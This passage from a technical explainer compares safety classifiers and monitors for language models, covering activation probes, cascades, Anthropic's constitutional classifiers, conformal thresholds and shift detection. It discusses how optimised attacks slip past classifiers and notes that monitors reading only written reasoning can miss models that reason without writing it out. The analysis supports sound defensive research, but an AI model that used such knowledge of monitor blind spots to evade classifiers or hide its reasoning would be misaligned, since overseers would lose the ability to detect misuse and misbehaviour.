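Here A is the average false-alarm rate on the two ordinary sets, M is the average miss rate on the five attack sets, and S is the average false-alarm rate on the two security sets. For the selected probe, these are 0.97%, 16.5% and 9.1%, which gives a score of 2.6%. A detector that never flagged anything would score 5/57, or 8.8%.

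The weights express a belief about how common attacks are and how much each error costs. If a is the attack share, the expected cost per input is

a × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − a) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

Weighting ordinary false alarms ten times as heavily as misses means that (1 − a) × the harm of a false alarm is ten times a × the harm of a miss, where a is the share of inputs that are attacks. If the two errors are equally harmful, attacks must make up 1 in 11 inputs. A miss is 9.9 times as harmful as a false alarm if attacks make up 1% of inputs, and about 1,000 times as harmful if they make up 0.01%. All three pairs of attack share and relative harm fit the same weights, so a developer who wants to reuse the weights has to check whether at least one such pair is plausible for their own system.

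The weight of 2 can be interpreted similarly. If flagging a harmless security question is as bad as flagging any other harmless prompt, the weights imply that such questions make up about 4% of harmless traffic. But Kramár and colleagues consider these false alarms more acceptable than others, so the weights would also be consistent with a larger share.

### The same probe on short and long prompts

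The table gives false-alarm rates on ordinary prompts, miss rates on attacks, and the weighted error over all nine sets. Gemini 2.5 Flash is used here as a classifier, prompted to detect cyber misuse.

| Classifier | Short ordinary, flagged | Long ordinary, flagged | Short attacks, missed | Long attacks, missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 2.04% |
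| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 2.38% |
| Rolling-window probe (selected) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 3.53% |
| Linear probe, average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 6.18% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% | 38.14% |

The last two probes look fairly similar on short prompts, but on long ones the averaging probe misses almost every attack and the MultiMax probe flags four in five harmless prompts. The MultiMax probe's weighted error is more than four times that of a detector that never flags anything. The validation data contained no long prompts, so choosing the threshold on that data could not have revealed either failure.

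The attention probe also missed most long attacks. Dilution of the attention weights explains this better than the account from Kramár and colleagues, who write that the probe's softmax weighting causes too many false alarms on long prompts. The probe flagged no ordinary long prompts in this test. Training on long prompts largely fixed the missed attacks but made training 22 times as expensive.

On jailbreaks, the miss rate was 2.41% for the selected probe, 8.74% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 70.48% for the averaging probe. On automated red teaming, the rates were 42.46%, 20.65% and 47.56%, respectively.

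Kramár and colleagues also searched about 2,500 probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The best design had a weighted error of 2.53%. The search received feedback from some long prompts, so this design's good results on long prompts are less surprising than the rolling-window probe's. The rolling-window probe beat this design in only 51% of resamplings of the training runs, so the experiment does not show which is better.

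The classifiers' ranking depends on the error weights. An earlier version of the study gave misses a weight of 1 instead of 5. With thresholds chosen for those weights, Gemini 2.5 Flash falls from first place to eighth. It answers only yes or no, so it has no threshold to adjust, and its many false alarms on security questions count for more relative to misses. The attention probe rises to third, although it misses 92.21% of long attacks. Kramár and colleagues raised the weight on misses because the lower weight produced extremely high miss rates.

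### Sending uncertain inputs to a language model

A *cascade* combines a cheap classifier with an expensive one. In this study the cheap one is the selected probe, and it has two thresholds, t₀ and t₁:

1. If the score is at or below t₀, the system lets the prompt through.
2. If the score is at or above t₁, the system flags it.
3. If the score lies between them, a language model decides.

For example, with thresholds of −2 and 3, the probe alone would classify inputs that score −4 or 5, and the language model would classify an input that scores 1.

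To find good thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with a system in which the language model classifies every prompt. They then move prompts to the probe step by step from both ends of its score range, passing those with the lowest scores and flagging those with the highest. At each step they choose the end that adds less weighted error per language model call avoided. Some steps reduce the error, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.

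The best combination of the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone. It sent about 8% of inputs to Flash, so the probe's coverage, in selective classification terms, was about 92%. (In an appendix, the share sent to Flash is about 3% for what appears to be the same setting.) A cheaper setting also did better than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of Flash's cost.

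The size of the improvement is uncertain. Most of the error bars overlap, and Kramár and colleagues chose the best setting using the test results, which makes it look slightly better than a setting fixed in advance. Their error bars also treat the inputs sent to Flash as a random sample, which is an approximation. If the cascade sent Flash a random 8% of inputs, its error would be about 2.6%, between the probe's and Flash's. A cascade can do better than both only because it sends Flash the inputs on which the probe is most likely to be wrong.

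A cascade cannot catch an attack that the probe scores below t₀, because that attack never reaches the language model. The share of inputs between the thresholds also depends on the mix of inputs, so it could be quite different from 8% in real traffic, where harmless prompts are far more common than in the test.

### A hundred attacks in a million inputs

The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and missed 8.58% of short attacks. If a service received a million short inputs, 100 of them attacks, the probe would catch about 91 attacks and wrongly flag about 7,000 ordinary prompts. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, would be 91 / 7,091, or about 1.3%.

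Catching all 100 attacks would raise precision only to 1.4%, because nearly all the flags come from harmless inputs. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. Rates that low are hard to measure, because only about three of the 33,132 ordinary short prompts listed in the paper's test data would trigger a false alarm.

Whether 7,000 false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens to flagged requests. Refusing 7,000 harmless requests to stop 91 attacks may be unacceptable, but sending all 7,091 to a second classifier takes little compute. If that classifier cleared 95% of the harmless requests and kept 95% of the attacks flagged, about 350 false alarms and 87 attacks would remain, and precision would rise to 20%.

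In *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026) examine how common measures change with the share of anomalies, which here means the attack share. One of them is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and the share of attacks caught. Another is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between a detector's flags and the true labels, which they rescale so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The next table applies these measures to a detector with the selected probe's two error rates:

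| Attack share | Precision | F1 | MCC, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.2% | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 93.6% | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1% | 56.9% | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| 0.1% | 11.6% | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| 0.01% | 1.3% | 0.03 | 0.55 |

The detector tells attacks from harmless inputs equally well in every row, with the same false-alarm rate, miss rate and AUROC. But its F1 score falls from 0.95 on a balanced benchmark to 0.03 when one input in 10,000 is an attack.

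Hermary and colleagues also studied AUPR, the area under the curve that plots precision against the share of anomalies caught. When they cut anomalies from 50% to 5% of the data and kept the error rates fixed, AUPR fell by at least 0.2 for most combinations of error rates. Random guessing gets an AUPR roughly equal to the share of anomalies in the data, so it scores 0.90 on a common CIFAR-10 test in which one class is normal and the other nine are anomalies. When anomalies are 5% of the data, random guessing gets an F1 score below 0.1, so a detector with a modest F1 may be far better than chance.

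AUROC is independent of the share of attacks only on average. Hermary and colleagues scored random predictions 100 times at each ratio of attacks to harmless inputs, and at extreme ratios a lucky run could reach an AUROC of about 0.75. A useless detector can therefore look respectable in a test with very few attacks. AUROC also gives little indication of how many false alarms a detector raises, because thousands of them may be a tiny fraction of all harmless inputs.

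Tests can avoid some of these problems by reporting miss rates and false-alarm rates separately. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that monitor other models' misbehaviour in question answering, coding and reasoning. Its 3,010 test samples pair misbehaviour with harmless cases, which makes it harder for a monitor to succeed by recognising a topic. If it flags everything on that topic, its false-alarm rate also rises. Across 22 models, lower miss rates consistently came with higher false-alarm rates.

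### Rates from deployed classifiers

Kramár and colleagues report test results, not how often Google's probes flag live traffic. Anthropic has published such a figure for the classifiers that guard its Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a cascade whose first stage is a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe monitors the prompt and the response while Claude is writing. When its score exceeds a threshold, a second classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines their logits:

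final logit = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Unlike the Gemini cascade, this one never blocks an exchange on the probe's score alone. Combining the probe with the second classifier helps because their scores are less correlated than those of two language-model classifiers, so their mistakes overlap less.

Cunningham and colleagues also average the probe's logits over 16 neighbouring tokens during training, much as the rolling-window probe does with ten, to prevent single tokens from triggering false alarms. Each training label covers a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly, so they weight the loss at each position by the exponential of its averaged logit. If two positions have averaged logits of 2 and −2, the first gets 98% of the weight, so scoring a harmless beginning as harmless adds almost nothing to the loss.

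In a trial on real traffic from December 2025 to January 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the complete system flagged 0.05%. Out of a million exchanges, that is about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals. The 0.05% counts both false alarms and any attacks the system caught. If 100 exchanges in a million were attacks and the system caught them all, the false-alarm rate would be 0.04% and precision would be 20%. The actual precision can't be calculated from the published figures because nobody knows the true share of attacks.

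Anthropic had reported a refusal rate of 0.38% for an earlier version of its classifiers in 2025, which makes the new rate look almost eight times lower. The comparison within the new paper shows a smaller change:

| System | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found | Red-team attempts | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 100% |
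| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% |
| Two-stage cascade with a probe | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% |

The final system refused more traffic than the two before it. Its clearest advantage is its cost, which is about an eighth that of the cascade without a probe.

The table has no miss rate. A "serious vulnerability" is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The attempts came from people searching for weaknesses, so they are not a sample of real attacks. The counts are small. Even if the attempts were independent, one discovery in 198,000 would be compatible with a true rate from 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts. That range includes the 0.019 measured for the oldest system. The reward scheme and the questions also changed between some of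 the tests.

Comparing the Gemini probe's 0.7% with Claude's 0.05% does not show which company has the better detector. The Gemini rate comes from running a cyberattack probe on a test set of prompts, and cyberattacks closely resemble legitimate security work. Claude's rate is for a two-stage system that looks for a different kind of misuse in live traffic.

Red-team results also go out of date as attackers improve. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (October 2026) reports that the company met its goal of building an automated red-teaming system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all its bug-bounty participants combined. The comparison used bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers from April to September 2026.

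Anthropic's interpretability team also wants to use activations to catch misbehaviour by Claude itself, which is a different task from detecting misuse by its users. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says this has become more urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Lindsey's example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

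## Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate, and what shift does to them

Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold by its error on validation prompts, which does not guarantee its error rate on later prompts. *Conformal calibration* chooses the threshold so that the error rate on the next input is guaranteed to be, on average, below a set limit. The guarantee holds for any classifier, however inaccurate, but it assumes that future inputs resemble those used to set the threshold.

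### A 1% false-alarm limit from 999 harmless inputs

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version, split conformal calibration, which keeps the calibration data separate from the training data. One of their examples is a filter for toxic comments that needs only non-toxic comments for calibration. To limit the false-alarm rate to α:

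1. Score n harmless inputs that the detector did not train on.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Take the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. Flag a new input if its score exceeds the threshold.

With 999 calibration inputs and a limit of 1%, the threshold is the 990th score from the bottom (1,000 × 0.99), so nine calibration scores lie above it. A new harmless input from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The detector flags it only if it lands in the top ten, which has a probability of 1%. This limit requires at least 99 calibration inputs. With 50, even a threshold at the highest score would allow a false-alarm rate of 1 in 51, or about 2%.

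The 1% is an average over possible calibration sets. The true rate varies between sets of 999 according to a Beta(10, 990) distribution, and falls between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of them. A developer who wants to be 95% sure that the rate is at most 1% can set the threshold at the 995th score instead, which lowers the average rate to 0.5% but catches fewer attacks. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that statisticians used such ranked scores to control false alarms long before language-model monitors existed.

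The limit on false alarms does not limit misses. A detector that scored inputs at random would also meet the 1% limit, but it would miss 99% of attacks.

### Where the assumption fails

The ranking argument requires the calibration inputs and the new input to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 1,000 inputs is equally probable. Independent draws from the same source meet this condition, but a new kind of harmless input does not. Biswas's detectors, with thresholds set for 1% false alarms, flagged up to 46% of harmless prompts from another collection.

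Attacks can push the miss rate above its guaranteed limit, but they do not affect a limit on false alarms, which concerns only harmless inputs. A developer can set the threshold low enough to catch 99% of known attacks, but an attacker can then search for one that scores below it. The new attack is not exchangeable with the old ones, so the guarantee does not cover it, and the miss rate could rise to 100%.

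### A guarantee that leaves out the rare class

Conformal methods usually return a set of labels instead of a single flag. Each label's score is one minus the probability the classifier gives it. The threshold comes from the scores of the correct labels in the calibration data, and the set includes every label whose score is at or below the threshold. *Conformal coverage* is the probability that the set contains the correct label. In selective classification, coverage means the share of inputs answered.

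Suppose the target is 98% and a service receives 10,000 messages, 100 of them attacks:

| Messages | Number | Sets containing the correct label | Conformal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 9,900 | 9,810 | 99.1% |
| Attacks | 100 | 5 | 5.0% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,815 | 98.2% |

The system meets its target even though the prediction sets for 95 of the 100 attacks omit the label "attack". The guarantee applies to the average over all inputs, and attacks are too rare to affect that average much.

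A developer can instead set a separate threshold for each label, using only calibration inputs with that label. This guarantees conformal coverage within each class, and the guarantee still holds if the share of attacks changes, as long as the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. A 95% guarantee for attacks requires at least 19 known attacks, and a 99% guarantee requires at least 99. If the classifier separates the classes poorly, many prediction sets will contain both labels, and the system will have to abstain or ask for a review.

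### Stopping a language model during its answer

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply the idea to text that a language model is still writing. In their CRC Monitor, a separate verifier model scores the output after every step, with higher scores meaning safer. The monitor raises an alarm, which can stop the model, as soon as a score falls below a threshold λ. CRC stands for *conformal risk control*, which extends conformal calibration to other kinds of error. To limit false alarms to ε, the monitor uses the largest λ for which

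n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

where R(λ) is the share of n safe calibration outputs that would trigger an alarm. With 999 safe outputs and a limit of 1%, at most nine may do so, as in the earlier example. The limit applies to the whole output. If each step had its own independent 1% chance of a false alarm, an output of 20 steps would have an 18% chance.

Schirmer and colleagues compared the monitor with e-valuator, which uses the whole history of scores. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a news summary of the study, gives these results for a 20% false-alarm limit:

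| Outputs | Caught, CRC Monitor | Caught, e-valuator | Average alarm point, CRC Monitor | Average alarm point, e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong mathematics by Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% of the way through | 40% |
| Wrong mathematics by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| Harmful text, FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Harmful conversations, Anthropic Red Teaming | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

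Much of the difference between the last two rows comes from the use of different verifiers. The FineHarm verifier was trained on that dataset's own training examples, whereas the red-teaming test used Llama Guard, a general safety classifier. The alarm points cover only the outputs that each monitor caught, so CRC Monitor's earlier alarms in the last row may partly reflect which conversations it caught. A 20% limit is very loose for a chatbot, since it allows the monitor to interrupt one safe answer in five.

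The same method can limit misses if it is calibrated on unsafe outputs, but Schirmer and colleagues found that a low miss limit brought a high false-alarm rate. They assume that calibration and deployment data come from the same distribution and did not test the monitor under shift.

### Noticing that the inputs have changed

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) studies what happens when that assumption fails. The figures here come from the revised version, for which Leong corrected the detector code and reran the main experiment in October 2026.

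The main detector compares the classifier's last 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic:

D = largest gap, over all values x, between the share of recent scores at or below x and the share of reference scores at or below x

If 95% of reference scores but only 65% of recent ones are below 0.5, D is at least 0.30. Leong ran the detector on 50 harmless streams, recorded the highest D in each, and set the alarm threshold at the 97th percentile of those 50 values.

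Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The shifts were paraphrased harmful prompts, prompts in Singlish, attacks within long texts, real jailbreaks, and attacks with computer-optimised suffixes. In 86.8% of 800 runs with four safety classifiers, the detector raised an alarm after the shift began and stayed quiet on a matching harmless stream. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came on average about 40 prompts after the shift. Every other run failed because of an early or false alarm.

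This was an easy test because the stream switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. For 200 of the 300 long texts, the software cut off the harmful passage before the classifier saw it, so the detector was raising alarms in response to the harmless text around it. In a separate simulation with a constant mixture, KS caught 80% of shifts only when shifted prompts made up at least 20% of the stream. CUSUM, which accumulates small deviations over time, needed only 4% but took about 930 prompts.

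Leong also tested a *scan martingale*, which bets repeatedly against the assumption that new scores resemble the reference. A score with a p-value of 0.01 (lower means more unusual) multiplies the stake by 7.5, while a p-value of 0.5 roughly halves it. An alarm sounds when a stake has grown a thousandfold, so four consecutive scores with p-values of 0.01 are enough. The martingale raised false alarms on at most 1% of harmless streams, compared with 2% to 9.5% for KS, but with two of the classifiers it caught far fewer weak shifts than KS did. It has no proven limit on false alarms over long periods.

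Two further tests exposed more serious weaknesses. When the harmless traffic also included creative writing, code and long conversations, the KS false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on similar traffic lowered it to 2.6%. The other test used 22 attacks optimised to get a safe score from one classifier, DeBERTa. The detector monitoring DeBERTa's scores missed the shift in 38 of 40 runs, because a successful attack scores like harmless traffic. The same attacks raised Llama Guard's scores, and the detector monitoring those scores detected the shift in 14 of 40 runs. All these runs reused the same 22 attacks, so they do not give a reliable detection rate.

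### Reweighting after an alarm

Leong's system responds to an alarm by recalculating the conformal threshold with a method from *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). The method weights each calibration score by how common its input is in the new data divided by how common it was in the old data. Suppose nine calibration scores run from 0.1 to 0.9 and the target is 80%. With equal weights, the threshold is 0.8. If the inputs behind the three highest scores are now three times as common, the total weight is 6 + 9 + 1 = 16, counting 1 for the new input. The scores up to 0.8 now have only 12/16 of the weight, or 75%, so the threshold rises to 0.9.

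The method needs no new labels, but it needs accurate weights, and the probability of each label for a given input must stay the same. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also covers reweighting for a known change in class proportions.

Leong estimated the weights by training a simple classifier to tell the internal features of old inputs from those of new ones, and limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10. With these and other simplifications, the guarantee no longer applies. The table shows measured conformal coverage, with a target of 90%. In the last three columns, the arrows point from the value before adaptation to the value after.

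| Classifier | Before the shift | Paraphrased attacks | Real jailbreaks | Optimised suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91.0% | 39.5% → 78.5% | 82.5% → 98.5% | 58.5% → 60.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88.0% | 36.5% → 37.0% | 79.0% → 81.0% | 90.0% → 90.0% |
| Llama Guard | 89.0% | 17.5% → 19.0% | 54.0% → 56.0% | 63.0% → 73.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19.0% → 19.5% | 69.0% → 76.5% | 47.0% → 53.0% |

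For the last three classifiers, the features had so many dimensions that old and new inputs could be separated perfectly. Every calibration input therefore looked impossible under the new distribution and got the minimum weight of 0.1. Equal weights leave the calibration scores unchanged, so the system appeared to adapt but changed almost nothing. Reducing the features to 32 dimensions raised conformal coverage on real jailbreaks to 88.5% for Llama Guard and 89.5% for ShieldGemma. But the weights on Llama Guard's 300 calibration examples then became so uneven that the examples provided only as much information as about 20 equally weighted ones, which makes the threshold much less certain.

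The comparison also has a more basic flaw, which is that all the calibration prompts were harmless and all the prompts after the shift were labelled harmful. The 91% was therefore measured on harmless prompts and the 39.5% on attacks, for which a threshold based on harmless prompts gives no guarantee. Some of the fall would probably have occurred with familiar attacks too. Leong also did not measure how often the sets contained both labels, so DeBERTa's 98.5% could partly reflect more abstention.

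### Adjusting the threshold after every answer

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, require no knowledge of how the data are changing, but they need the true label after every prediction. Their method adjusts the error level αₜ that determines the threshold:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target error rate, and errₜ is 1 if the set did not contain the true label and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and a step size γ of 0.005, each error lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which makes later sets larger. Each success raises αₜ by 0.0005, so nine successes reverse the effect of one error.

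The long-run error rate approaches the target for any sequence of inputs, even one an attacker has chosen. With these settings, the gap between the error rate and the target after T predictions is at most 181/T, so guaranteeing a gap of no more than one percentage point takes 18,100 labelled predictions. With a larger step size, the threshold adapts faster but the set sizes are less stable. In tests on share-price volatility, a fixed threshold missed the target error rate for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while an adaptive threshold kept the error rate close to it. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) extends the results to shorter periods under weaker assumptions.

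The guarantee still applies only to the average error over all inputs. If attacks are 1% of traffic, a system can miss every one and stay within a 10% error rate.

### Allowing for a limited attack

Robust conformal methods instead raise the threshold in advance by the most that an attacker could change a score. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) describes a method that averages an input's score over many copies with random noise added, then converts the average to the scale of a standard normal distribution. If the noise has standard deviation σ, changing the input by a distance ε can move the converted score by at most ε/σ. With σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.125, the threshold rises by 0.5 on the converted scale, which raises a threshold of 0.90 on the original scale to 0.96.

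These methods need no labels after deployment, but a higher threshold lets more labels into each set. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) reports that a corrected version of the noise method often produces trivial sets, which rule out no labels. *Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023) keeps the sets smaller by protecting against only a chosen proportion of possible changes. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) uses a single noisy copy of each input. It guarantees conformal coverage on average over the noise, but an attacker can break that guarantee if the noise is fixed.

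A limit on the size of a change suits small pixel changes better than attacks on text, where an attacker can rewrite the whole message. Leong removed a section on certified robustness from the earlier version because the assumption of normally distributed noise had not been validated for attacks that replace words or parts of words.

### When labels arrive late or never

Leong leaves online adjustment to future work. Safety monitors rarely get true labels immediately, and if each label arrives 1,000 messages late, the threshold cannot reflect errors on the most recent 1,000 messages. If no labels arrive, Gibbs and Candès's method cannot run. Treating unlabelled predictions as correct would be worse than leaving the threshold alone, because αₜ would rise from 0.1 to 1 in 1,800 steps and the prediction sets would become empty. Reviewing only flagged messages gives a biased signal, because reviewers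 see false alarms but no misses.

A limit on false alarms is much easier to keep up to date than a limit on misses. If one message in 10,000 is an attack, a developer can recalibrate the false-alarm limit on recent traffic without labels, because a threshold that flags at most 1% of all messages flags at most 1.0001% of harmless ones. Recalibrating a limit on misses requires recent attacks, and reviewers would have to read about 990,000 random messages to find the 99 needed for a 1% limit.
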